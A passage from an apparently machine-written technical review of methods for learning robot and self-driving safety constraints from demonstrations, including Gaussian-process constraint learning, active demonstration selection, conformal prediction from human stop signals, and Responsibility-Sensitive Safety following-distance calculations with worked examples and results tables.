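and the largest solution has its centre at 0.275 and s = 0.025. The solver then excludes this box, looks for the next largest, and continues until nothing is left. The paper proves that the boxes then cover all of F, and that the search always ends if the unsafe set is a union of boxes. For other forms of rule, the method can use slanted shapes called zonotopes, but this took 30 minutes in one two-dimensional test.

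The belief is a *prior* p, the distribution assumed before any demonstration, restricted to F and rescaled:

b(θ) = p(θ) / (total of p over F) if θ is in F, and 0 otherwise

The planner then solves the forward problem with a *chance constraint*:

minimise J(trajectory)

subject to P(trajectory is safe) ≥ 1 − ε

With many parameters, this probability is too hard to calculate exactly for every candidate trajectory, so the planner chooses boxes inside F that contain at least 1 − ε of the belief and looks for a trajectory that is safe for every parameter value in them. With ε = 0.2, it could choose the values from 0.25 to 0.29 m and keep the cup 0.29 m away. The trajectory is then safe with probability at least 1 − ε, and possibly higher, because it may also be safe for values outside the boxes. However, a more efficient trajectory may exist.

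This guarantee covers only problems the solver can handle in this form. For more complicated robots, the method samples possible rules from the belief, typically 100, and plans with those. The resulting plans may not meet the required probability.

### Learning while the robot moves

As the robot moves, it updates its belief by discarding every parameter value that forbids a state found to be safe or permits a state found to be unsafe. The method can also prepare alternative plans for places where a surprise is possible.

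The researchers tested this on simulated robots in three settings. In each, they compared it with an optimistic planner, which assumes that uncertain space is free, and with one other method.

| Test | Measure | Belief-based planner | Other method | Optimistic planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor with an unknown load | Violations | 0.54 | 1.30 (obeys as many sampled rules as it can) | 9.10 |
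| Seven-jointed arm at a shelf | Joint movement (radians) | 8.19 | 18.24 (no demonstrations) | 143.31 |
| Quadrotor in a maze | Control effort | 1.28 | 6.29 (stays in the guaranteed safe set) | 5.51 |

The loaded quadrotor had one demonstration and seven unknown parameters, six for an obstacle and one for the motors. It could not satisfy every possible rule within its time limit, so its first planned path went over all the possible obstacles, with some risk of exceeding the motor limit.

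In the maze test, five demonstrations revealed five obstacles but little about their size, which left 30 uncertain parameters. The worst-case planner, which stayed in the guaranteed safe set, used almost five times as much control effort as the belief-based planner. The belief-based planner took a possible short cut, but only where the quadrotor could see the uncertain area in time to brake, so it never had to touch an obstacle to learn about it.

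After two demonstrations, the arm swung round the uncertain part of the shelf and bumped into a box that the demonstrations had not revealed. No single forbidden box could account for both the demonstrations and the collision, so the method switched to two forbidden boxes and found a new path. Processing the contact took 30 minutes, because any of 300 points on the hand could have been the one that made contact. Processing a laser scan with 30,000 points took 1.4 seconds, because each point is known to be safe or unsafe.

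The first plan for the loaded quadrotor was safe for 69.1% of the belief, and the four backup plans were safe for between 54.9% and 98% of the updated belief. Over 500,000 simulated trials, the number of violations closely matched the number predicted from these probabilities. Each trial's true rule was drawn from the belief itself, so the match confirms the calculation but does not test whether the belief suits real rules.

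Updating during the task works only if the robot's sensors can distinguish safe states from unsafe ones. A bump sensor or a laser scanner can locate a shelf, but neither can detect that 0.28 m is too close to a vase whose owner wants 0.30 m. Evidence for that kind of rule has to come from the person.

### When the shape is unknown too

*Gaussian Process Constraint Learning for Scalable Chance-Constrained Motion Planning from Demonstrations* replaces the belief over a few parameters with a belief over the whole function g. A Gaussian process gives a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for g at each state, and describes how the values at different states vary together. The standard deviation is small near the data and grows farther away.

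The data come from the KKT conditions in two steps, the first of which finds where a demonstration touches the boundary. At each time step, the solver sets the unknown rule's multiplier to zero and checks whether the known constraints alone can satisfy stationarity. At the recorded waypoint (0, 0.30), the cost gradient is (0, 1.2) and no known constraint cancels it, so the unknown rule must be active there, meaning g = 0.

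The second step finds the gradient of g. Since the true multiplier is unknown, the solver sets it to 1, and stationarity gives ∇g = (0, −1.2). The true gradient is (0, −0.6), because the true multiplier is 2. The recovered gradient is twice as long but points in the right direction, towards the vase, and the direction determines the shape of the boundary. When a car brakes or turns near an obstacle, several gradient directions may fit because of the car's own limits, so the method keeps only the points where one direction fits.

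The probability that one state is safe is Φ(−μ/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With μ = −0.02 and σ = 0.01, it is 97.7%. For a path of 30 such states, the probability would be about 50% if their errors were independent and 97.7% if they were perfectly correlated. Errors at neighbouring states are usually correlated, so the planner uses the covariances to calculate the joint probability for the whole path. It builds a tree of short movements from the start and adds a movement only if the path up to that point is safe with the required probability, which was 0.9 in the experiments.

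The next table compares the Gaussian process with the earlier KKT method that builds the unsafe set from boxes. Each cell gives the percentage of states wrongly marked safe, then the percentage wrongly marked unsafe. The middle column adds a margin of two standard deviations to the learned constraint.

| Unknown region | Mean only | Two-deviation margin | Boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall of a hollow cup | 0.004 / 0.02 | 0 / 3.5 | 22.6 / 5.3 |
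| High ground, for a car | 1.7 / 0.4 | 0.07 / 64.8 | 5.9 / 0.1 |
| Two boxes, for a quadrotor | 3.2 / 1.6 | 0.2 / 86.6 | 0 / 0 |
| Tree, for a quadrotor | 0.6 / 0.7 | 0.004 / 31.4 | 14.9 / 0.2 |
| Obstacle, for a three-jointed arm | 1.4 / 0.7 | 0.01 / 70.6 | 17.2 / 0.8 |

The margin removes nearly all the dangerous errors, but in three of the five tests it also wrongly rules out most of the safe space or a large part of the map. A planner that relies on such a map has to stay close to the demonstrations. The box method made no errors when the obstacle consisted of two boxes and the solver was given this information.

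The paper shows five plans for the car and six for the quadrotor near the tree, and all 11 obeyed the true constraint. Eleven plans are too few to confirm a safety probability of 0.9. If each plan had only an 80% chance of being safe, all 11 would be safe about 9% of the time.

Planning took 90 seconds to 3 minutes on average, which is too slow for a moving robot that must replan. The time needed for exact Gaussian process calculations also grows roughly with the cube of the amount of data, so twice as many boundary points take about eight times as long. Zhang and colleagues list this poor scaling as a drawback, along with the need for known dynamics. The method needs many boundary points to reduce its uncertainty, and it assumes that the demonstrations are exactly locally optimal, which was true in these tests because a solver had generated them.

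### Choosing the next demonstration

If boundary points are what the learner lacks, it can ask for demonstrations that produce them. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* chooses a start and a goal, and the demonstrator supplies the path between them. Each round has four steps:

1. Draw several possible constraint functions from the Gaussian process.
2. On the boundary of each, find the point where the Gaussian process has the highest variance.
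3. Choose a start and a goal on either side of this point, so that an efficient path between them should press against the boundary there.
4. Record the new demonstrations and update the Gaussian process.

Suppose every recording so far passes above the vase, and one sampled function puts the boundary below it at (0, −0.30). The algorithm picks a point slightly inside the forbidden region, such as (0, −0.28), and draws a horizontal line through it. The line leaves the forbidden disc at about x = ±0.11, so the algorithm might choose (−0.12, −0.28) as the start and (0.12, −0.28) as the goal. The straight path between them would break the rule, so the demonstrator has to bend it around the lower edge.

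This works where the forbidden region bulges outwards. Where it curves inwards, a path along the boundary need not touch the region at the chosen point. Because the true shape is unknown in advance, the algorithm also tries a second pair, placed along the gradient.

In simulation, the chosen demonstrations gave more accurate constraints than demonstrations with random starts and goals:

| Robot and region | Errors with chosen demonstrations | Errors with random ones |
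|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot, first shape | 0.04% | 2.12% |
| Wheeled robot, second shape | 0% | 0.88% |
| Wheeled robot, third shape | 0.44% | 5.08% |
| Quadcopter, hourglass shape | 0.81% | 5.77% |
| Point robot in three dimensions | 0.86% | 2.76% |

For the wheeled robot, most of the difference was near the edges of the obstacles, where clearance matters. These percentages count both unsafe states marked safe and safe states marked unsafe. The paper's maps show fewer of each, but it does not give separate rates. For the seven-jointed arm, both in simulation and on hardware, the paper shows only maps of selected slices and gives no accuracy figure, because seven dimensions are hard to sample. The hardware test therefore gives little indication of how often an unsafe posture would be marked safe.

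Asking for demonstrations near an uncertain boundary is risky. The algorithm required most starts and goals to be safe with a probability of only 0.55, and some with only 0.3. This is harmless in a simulator, but near a real vase a person should check each start and goal before moving the cup there.

### What the probabilities depend on

A calculated risk of 0.2 depends first on the prior. For the same recording, the path at 0.29 m breaks the rule with probability 0.36 if the prior density rises linearly from zero at 0.25 m, making larger clearances more likely, and with probability 0.04 if it falls linearly to zero at 0.30 m. In *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning*, a prior that favoured larger obstacles produced more cautious paths from the same demonstration.

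A uniform prior is not neutral either, because the risk it assigns to a path depends on whether the prior is over the clearance d or its square. After the earlier recording at 0.45 m, d could be anything from 0 to 0.45 m. If d is uniform over that range, a path at 0.30 m has a 33% chance of breaking the rule. KCL, the video method, fits the square of the clearance, and a uniform prior over the square raises that chance to 56%.

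The assumed quality of the demonstrator has an odder effect. These are the results for the path at 0.29 m if the engineer changes only the allowance for inefficiency and keeps a uniform belief:

| Allowance | Possible clearances (m) | Probability of breaking the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.30 | 1 |
| 2.6% | 0.25 to 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 5% | 0.195 to 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 10% | 0 to 0.30 | 0.03 |

An engineer who trusts the demonstrator less sets a larger allowance, which makes the path appear safer because it only adds smaller clearances to the range. A cautious engineer might therefore raise the allowance and end up with a riskier plan.

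The belief also depends on how probable the demonstration is under each rule. The uncertainty-aware method treats a demonstration as equally likely under every rule that makes it locally optimal, but the maximum-entropy model does not. After the earlier recording of a straight path at a height of 0.40 m, the maximum-entropy model would favour a clearance of 0.40 m over no rule by more than two to one, while the uncertainty-aware method would leave the prior unchanged.

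If the form of the rule is wrong, more data can narrow the belief without correcting it. The person in the earlier example passes the vase at 0.30 m when moving slowly and at 0.40 m when moving fast. If the rule has a single clearance, each new recording of a slow movement strengthens the belief that it is 0.30 m, and the planner then treats a fast pass at that distance as certainly safe. In the shelf example, only a collision revealed that the arm's assumption was wrong. A Gaussian process makes the weaker assumption that g varies smoothly, but this can also be wrong. When the true obstacles were boxes, the process produced ripples around their sharp edges.

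### A guarantee from people's stop signals

*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) avoids all three assumptions. A person watches the robot, often in simulation, and stops it when its behaviour becomes unsafe. Conformal prediction then uses the ranking of past errors to set an alarm for future ones.

Suppose a person has stopped the arm 19 times for bringing the cup too close to the vase. If the next stop comes from the same conditions, its distance is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to 20th, so it has a one-in-20 chance of being the largest. An alarm set at the largest of the 19 distances will therefore catch at least 95% of future stops on average. Catching 99% would take 99 stops. Feldman and colleagues' system measures how closely a state resembles the nearest recorded error, so it can also work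 with features of camera images. In 30 real quadcopter flights, a controller that switched to a backup when its plan entered the suspected region flew more safely than the original controller.

The guarantee limits missed errors but not false alarms, so an alarm that always sounds would satisfy it. It holds only if future errors resemble past ones. A faster arm or a fuller glass could break that condition. The backup controller could too, because a robot that avoids its past errors may make different ones.

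## Clearances between moving agents, chiefly in traffic

The safe distance from a moving agent depends on the robot's own brakes and on what the agent may do next. A car ahead can brake, for example, and a person across the table can reach out. A planner cannot prepare for everything physically possible, because a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway cannot stop neighbouring cars from swerving into it. The rule's parameters must therefore describe what the planner can reasonably expect other agents to do.

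### The following distance

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposes a set of safety rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). RSS is a mathematical interpretation of the duty of care, the legal principle that people should take reasonable care when their actions could harm others.

Suppose one car follows another. In the reasonable worst case, the front car suddenly brakes at up to a_lead. The rear car needs a response time ρ before it reacts, and may accelerate at up to a_acc in the meantime. It then brakes at a_own or harder until it stops. If the cars start at speeds v_r (rear) and v_f (front), three distances matter:

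distance covered during the response: v_r·ρ + ½·a_acc·ρ²

distance covered while braking: (v_r + ρ·a_acc)² / (2·a_own)

front car's stopping distance: v_f² / (2·a_lead)

The minimum gap is the sum of the first two minus the third, or zero if the result is negative. With both cars at 20 m/s, a response time of 0.5 s, an acceleration of 2 m/s² and lead braking of 8 m/s², the distances in metres are:

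| | Own braking 4 m/s² | Own braking 6 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| During the response | 10.25 | 10.25 |
| While braking | 55.1 | 36.8 |
| Front car's stopping distance | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| Minimum gap | 40.4 | 22.0 |

The formula compares only the cars' starting and stopping positions. This is enough if the rear car brakes less sharply than the front car. After the moment when their speeds are equal, the front car is slower, so the gap shrinks until both have stopped.

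Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, found that this argument fails when the rear car has the better brakes. If the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² and the front car at 4 m/s², the original formula gives a minimum gap of zero, because the rear car needs less distance to stop. But the rear car is briefly faster and gains 1.9 m on the front car before its better brakes take effect, so it would hit the front car. The paper's corrected formula sets the minimum gap at 1.9 m. The correction doesn't affect the two cases in the table.

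RSS also specifies what the rear car must do when the gap becomes too small. It may accelerate at up to a_acc during the response time, must then brake at a_own or harder until the gap is safe again, and must not set off if it has stopped. A car that follows these rules never hits the car ahead, as long as the car ahead stays within its assumed braking limit. This is because the gap must become too small before any collision, and when it first does, the rear car still has just enough room to stop. When several cars are nearby, the planner calculates an acceleration limit for each and obeys the lowest.

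Two cars driving towards each other in one lane need a gap at least as long as their combined stopping distances. Under RSS, the car on the wrong side should brake harder. If both are travelling at 20 m/s, and the car on the correct side brakes at 4 m/s² and the other at 6 m/s², they need 112 m between them.

The required gap depends heavily on the braking limit assumed for the lead car. With no limit, the planner would have to treat every car ahead as a stationary obstacle, and the 40.4 m gap would grow to 65.4 m. A limit of 6 m/s² would shrink the gap to 32.0 m, but if the lead car then braked at 8 m/s², the rear car could hit it at about 8 m/s. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set these parameters, because the values determine what every driver may assume about the others.

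### Fitting the parameters to recorded driving

*RSS Model Calibration and Evaluation for AV Driving Safety* (Huang, Elli and colleagues, 2021) uses optimisation to fit the RSS parameters to recordings and evaluates the result on everyday driving in Los Angeles. The method checks safe and safety-critical recordings against each other, so it doesn't need a large collection of crashes.

*eRSS-RAMP* (Lin, Javanmardi and colleagues, 2024) describes two further studies, by Naumann and colleagues and by Königshof and colleagues, that use highD, the German motorway recordings mentioned earlier, to choose the parameters for following and sideways distances. The aim was to find values that allow a thorough safety check without holding up traffic. The paper's own planner uses RSS distances to limit where a lane change may begin and end. Its response time of 0.83 s comes from trials of automated cars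 in California and would raise the 40.4 m gap in the example above to 50.9 m.

Fitting these parameters is harder than fitting a single clearance, because several combinations produce the same gap. Suppose a driver always stays 22.0 m behind the car in front at 20 m/s. With the response time and acceleration fixed as before, both of these explanations fit:

| Own braking (m/s²) | Lead braking (m/s²) | Gap behind a car at 20 m/s | Gap behind a standing car |
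|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8 | 22.0 m | 47.0 m |
| 4 | 4.61 | 22.0 m | 65.4 m |

The two explanations differ by 18 m when the driver approaches a standing queue, so the engineer needs recordings of that situation too. Recordings of emergency braking would help most, but they are rare, as the DeepUrban figures showed.

Parameters that fit the demonstrations well can also reproduce bad driving. In the American recordings described earlier, the 5th percentile of the time headway was about 0.74 seconds, which is 14.8 m at 20 m/s. If the rear car brakes at 6 m/s², RSS permits that gap only if the car ahead never brakes harder than about 6.2 m/s². If the car ahead braked at 8 m/s², the rear car could hit it at about 9 m/s. Drivers who follow this closely usually avoid a collision only because the car ahead seldom brakes so hard.

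### Ice, hills and worn brakes

*VLM-CASE* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites calibration studies showing that parameters matched to average driving may be too lax in bad weather and too cautious in good weather.

Koopman and colleagues list many reasons why braking varies. Ice and water reduce friction, a downhill slope works against the brakes, and a bend uses grip that the car needs for stopping. Brakes also wear and overheat. Even two cars on the same road may have different grip, for example if the front car drives in a cleared tyre track and the rear car drives on ice slightly to one side.

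They calculated the minimum gap between two cars travelling at 25 m/s, with a response time of 0.5 s. The table shows some of these gaps in metres. Braking is in units of g, the acceleration due to gravity, and each gap covers the worst combination within its ranges.

| Own braking | Lead braking 0.3–0.5 g | Lead braking 0.7–1.0 g | Lead braking above 1 g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05–0.1 g | 663.5 | 695.3 | 727.2 |
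| 0.3–0.4 g | 68.2 | 100.1 | 131.9 |
| 0.6–1.0 g | 8.8 | 40.5 | 72.4 |

No one would use a car that stayed 727 m behind the next one on a dry summer day, so Koopman and colleagues propose dividing driving conditions into many narrow sets, such as a flat, dry road or an icy hill, and proving the gap safe for the worst case within each set. It is still uncertain whether the car has chosen the right set, but it can use indirect evidence to choose. For example, if the temperature is below freezing and it has rained recently, the car should allow for patches of ice even if its sensors have detected none.

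### Letting a camera choose the parameters

VLM-CASE makes this choice with a vision-language model, which labels the road surface, weather, time of day and lighting in an image from the front camera. A table converts the surface label into a friction value μ, which is 0.8 for dry roads, 0.4 for wet roads and 0.2 for snow. The planner caps the assumed braking of its own car at μ times g and uses this limit in the RSS formula.

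In the earlier example with a mechanical braking limit of 6 m/s², the minimum gap is 22.0 m on a dry road, 41.4 m on a wet road and 97.6 m on snow. Most of the extra distance on snow comes from assuming that the car ahead can still brake at 8 m/s². If snow limited both cars equally, 20.7 m would be enough. The larger gap protects against cases like the cleared tyre track, but may be more cautious than a snow-covered road requires.

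Poor visibility adds a further margin:

extra gap = (d₀ + τ·v)·(1 − o)^α

Here o is a visibility score between 0 and 1, calculated from the other three labels, and d₀, τ and α are constants the designers choose. The envelope also applies one friction limit to braking and steering combined, so a car using grip to turn has less left for braking.

Yang and colleagues trained the model on images from the CARLA driving simulator. It then labelled all four features correctly in 98.3% of test images, up from 42.5% before. Each answer takes about 1.2 seconds, and the system requests one every two seconds, while a separate controller steers and brakes 20 times a second. A car moving at 20 m/s could travel about 64 m between a change in the camera image and the new limits, so the change has to be visible well ahead.

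In the main test, a car ahead braked hard to a stop. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the following car stayed in its lane and stopped at a safe distance. Each cell covers 18 runs.

| Controller | Dry, clear day | Wet, rainy night | Snow, clear night |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety envelope | 100 | 50.0 | 5.6 |
| Vision-language model adjusts planner settings only | 100 | 77.8 | 50.0 |
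| Envelope fixed for dry roads and clear visibility | 100 | 94.4 | 50.0 |
| VLM-CASE | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The fixed envelope failed mainly because the car slid out of its lane, and rarely because it followed too closely, so the test is better evidence for adapting the friction limit than for the new following distances. Adapting only friction was enough on snow, and adapting only visibility was enough on the wet road. When the car ahead drove at constant speed, VLM-CASE widened the average gap from 24 m on a clear day to 48 m on an unlit night, but the other controllers had no failures in that test either.

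The test conditions also matched the model's labels exactly. Real roads include black ice, which can look like a wet road, and surfaces that are partly clear. If the model labelled snow as dry, the car would drive with the same limits as the fixed envelope, which failed in half its runs on snow. The friction values came from calibration in the simulator, and the model selects among them but does not learn how much room drivers leave.

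### Learning what other drivers will do

Backward reachable tubes also suffer from worst-case assumptions. If another driver might do anything the car can physically do, a car in the next lane always looks dangerous. *Learning Autonomous Vehicle Safety Concepts from Demonstrations* (Leung, Veer and colleagues, 2022) learns narrower limits from safe driving and uses them to calculate a smaller unsafe region.

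One method assumes that a reasonable driver never enters a state from which a collision is unavoidable, and describes this behaviour with a control barrier function. In a simplified version, h is the distance left before a collision, and drivers never let it shrink faster than k·h. Suppose recorded drivers with 10 m left never approach faster than 5 m/s. The smallest k that fits is then 0.5 per second, and the planner can expect a driver with 4 m left to approach at no more than 2 m/s. A larger k would also fit, but it would allow for behaviour that no recorded driver showed.

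The real method uses two such rates, because braking and steering affect the distance only after they have changed the car's speed or direction. The optimiser penalises both recorded actions that break the limits and limits that are too loose. The second penalty levels off for very safe moments, so cars far apart have little influence. The method fixes the shape of the collision region in advance, as an ellipse around the car.

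The recordings came from a dataset of drivers weaving between motorway lanes. The method doesn't require access to the other driver's steering and pedal inputs, so a neural network predicts a range for them and the learner uses the worst value within three standard deviations. Leung and colleagues then treat the encounter as a game. The other driver makes the most dangerous move that still leaves the automated car at least one action within the learned limits, and the automated car has to find such an action.

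Leung and colleagues compared the resulting unsafe region with the one from standard worst-case reachability, which covered 10.92% of the states examined. They also tested two simpler assumptions: that both cars brake as hard as possible, and that both keep their speed and direction.

| Assumption about the cars | Unsafe in the worst case, but considered safe | Safe even in the worst case, but considered unsafe |
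|---|---|---|
| Learned limits | 1.30% | 0.15% |
| Both brake fully | 1.52% | 2.52% |
| Both keep their velocity | 1.49% | 2.79% |

The learned limits shrink the worst-case unsafe region by about an eighth and add very few needless alarms. The safety of the states removed from that region depends on other drivers staying within the limits, and a driver who is distracted or has a medical emergency may not.

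The team also scored recordings from the US 101 motorway in Los Angeles, which contain no collisions. A score below zero means that a collision may be unavoidable. The lowest score was −0.37 with the learned limits and −0.38 with the worst-case method, and the 5th percentiles were 0.23 and 0.24. In the closest encounters, the learned limits were almost as cautious as the worst-case method. Leung and colleagues did not test whether a car would drive better with the learned limits.

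### Who has to make room?

Leung and colleagues give the automated car the whole burden of satisfying the learned constraint. People usually share this burden unequally. A driver is normally more responsible for avoiding the car in front than the one behind. In *Learning Responsibility Allocations for Safe Human-Robot Interaction with Applications to Autonomous Driving*, Cosner, Chen and colleagues (2023) learn the shares from recordings.

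Suppose two cars are getting too close, and their braking and steering must together improve the rate at which the safety margin changes by R. Each car i must then contribute at least

R/2 + γᵢ

where γᵢ is its learned responsibility. A positive γᵢ means more than half, and the two values must add up to at least zero. If R is 2 m/s, the rear car's γ is 0.5 and the front car's is −0.5, the rear car must contribute 1.5 m/s and the front car 0.5 m/s. If the front car does nothing, the rear car's share leaves the pair 0.5 m/s short. The guarantee holds only if every car does its part.

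The safety margin is the smallest distance there would be between the two cars within one second if neither braked, accelerated or steered, minus a fixed 0.4 m. The method therefore takes the clearance as given and learns only who should act to maintain it. A neural network estimates γ from an overhead map and the cars' positions and speeds. Training raises γ as far as the recorded actions allow. As with the maximum-likelihood methods, the learned rule can therefore require caution that drivers showed only out of habit.

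The data came from the Boston Seaport part of the nuScenes dataset. The network learned that a following car has more responsibility than the car in front, and that a car waiting at a junction is responsible for not interfering with one already crossing.

Cosner and colleagues then used the learned shares in a safety filter and ran it in 120 simulated 10-second scenarios. They made the automated car accelerate 1 m/s² more than its human-like driving model specified, so that the filter would have something to correct.

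| Assumption | Recorded human driving that breaks the rule | Safety violations in simulation | Time off the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Others act as dangerously as possible | 43.99% | 0.83% | 1.48% |
| Equal shares | 8.13% | 2.50% | 0.59% |
| Learned shares | 9.51% | 0.83% | 0.54% |

People break the worst-case rule 44% of the time, so it clearly does not match human driving. The evidence that learned shares are safer than equal ones is much weaker. In 120 scenarios, there was one violation with learned shares (0.83%) and three with equal shares (2.50%), a difference that could easily be chance.

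The team also used the shares to analyse two crashes. In one, a car hit another from behind at a junction, and the team calculated that the rear car was to blame. In the other, a car turned onto a road in front of an approaching car, which kept accelerating. The turning car had more responsibility at first, but the approaching car broke its constraint by much more just before the crash. Cosner and colleagues interpret this to mean that the approaching driver was ultimately to blame, but acknowledge that other interpretations are possible. Data on what drivers usually do cannot determine what duties they have to each other, a question RSS leaves to law and regulation.

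### Learning a clearance from both parties

The KKT method can recover the clearance itself, but its original version assumes a single demonstrator. *Constraint Learning in Multi-Agent Dynamic Games from Demonstrations of Local Nash Interactions* (Zhang, Chiu and Chou, 2025) extends the method to several agents that respond to one another. It assumes the recorded paths form a *local Nash equilibrium*, in which no agent can improve its path by a small permitted change while the others keep to theirs.

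Suppose two people carry cups across a table in opposite directions, one from (−1, 0) to (1, 0) and the other from (1, 0) to (−1, 0). They pass each other at x = 0, at heights a and b, and each wants a short path. Their costs are 2 + 2a² and 2 + 2b², and the shared rule is that the cups must stay at least d apart. With a above b, stationarity gives one equation for each person:

4a − 2λ_A(a − b) = 0

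4b + 2λ_B(a − b) = 0

If the two people pass at heights of 0.20 and −0.10 m, λ_A is 1.33 and λ_B is 0.67. Both multipliers are positive, so the rule is active and d must equal the distance between the cups, 0.30 m. If each person moves aside by 0.15 m, both multipliers are 1 and d is again 0.30 m. The method can therefore recover the clearance regardless of how they share the detour.

A learner that treated the pair as one planner minimising their total cost would use a single multiplier for both equations, so it could explain the equal detour but not the unequal one. In the paper's tests, simple applications of the single-agent method failed to recover the constraints accurately. Methods that represented the constraints as costs did not recover enough information to plan safely.

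Zhang and colleagues combine the conditions for all agents into one mixed-integer program with shared rule parameters. As in the single-agent version, the learned safe and unsafe sets are provably conservative if the form of the rule is right, but this guarantee now also requires the recordings to be exact local equilibria.

If several values still fit, the method finds how far a proposed plan could shift before it became unsafe under any of them. Suppose d could be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.30 m and a plan keeps the cups 0.36 m apart. The plan leaves 6 cm beyond the largest possible d, so each cup can stray toward the other by anything less than 3 cm. The method can also rule out whole ranges of parameters that don't fit the recordings.

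The team tested the method in simulation and on hardware, using rules for avoiding collisions, staying close together and keeping another robot in view. Ground robots using a learned collision rule moved around one another without colliding. A robot using a learned line-of-sight rule kept a leader in view as the leader drove along a half-circle and then a wavy path.

The equilibrium assumption is harder to justify in traffic, because a driver who hasn't noticed the car alongside isn't responding to it. Like the single-agent version, the method loses its guarantee when the recordings are imperfect. It also requires knowing the agents' cost functions. The number of rules grows quickly with the number of agents, since ten cars form 45 pairs.

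### Learning the style and fixing the limits

*Inverse Learning for Human-Adaptive Motion Planning* (Menner, Berntorp and colleagues, 2019) uses recordings only to adjust how a car drives within the safety limits of an existing planner, so the limits themselves are not learned. The planner keeps its guarantees, including collision avoidance, and chooses the permitted path closest to the driver's style.

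The learned style includes how strongly a driver brakes and turns, and how much distance the driver prefers to keep. For the distance, the planner tries to reduce the shortfall

d_min + t_s·v − d

whenever this is positive. Here d is the current distance, v is the speed, and d_min and t_s are the driver's preferred minimum distance and safety time. At 50 km/h, a driver with a d_min of 5 m and a t_s of 1 s prefers about 19 m. If the car is only 15 m from an obstacle, the shortfall is about 4 m. The planner may accept this for a while, because it treats the preference as a target with normally distributed deviations.

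The learner sets d_min to the median of the smallest distances in the recording, so a single bad reading has little effect. To find t_s, it tries values from 0 to 10 seconds in steps of 0.01. Each value divides the recording into moments when traffic should affect the driver and moments when it should not. The learner fits a separate model to each group and keeps the value that gives the best fit.

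Four people drove a simulated car with a steering wheel for 15 minutes on an empty two-lane circuit, then for another 15 minutes among seven slower cars. One was a trained test driver who pushed the car to its limits. The fitted preferences differed between drivers, which supports personal settings, but four people are too few to show how widely preferences vary.

This arrangement works well with RSS. If the RSS minimum is 22.0 m, a car could follow at 30 m for someone who prefers that distance, but would stay 22.0 m back for someone who prefers 15 m. A careless demonstrator can therefore make the ride less comfortable without weakening the safety limit. Someone still has to choose the braking rates and response time used to calculate the 22.0 m, and the drivers' preferences provide no evidence for those.
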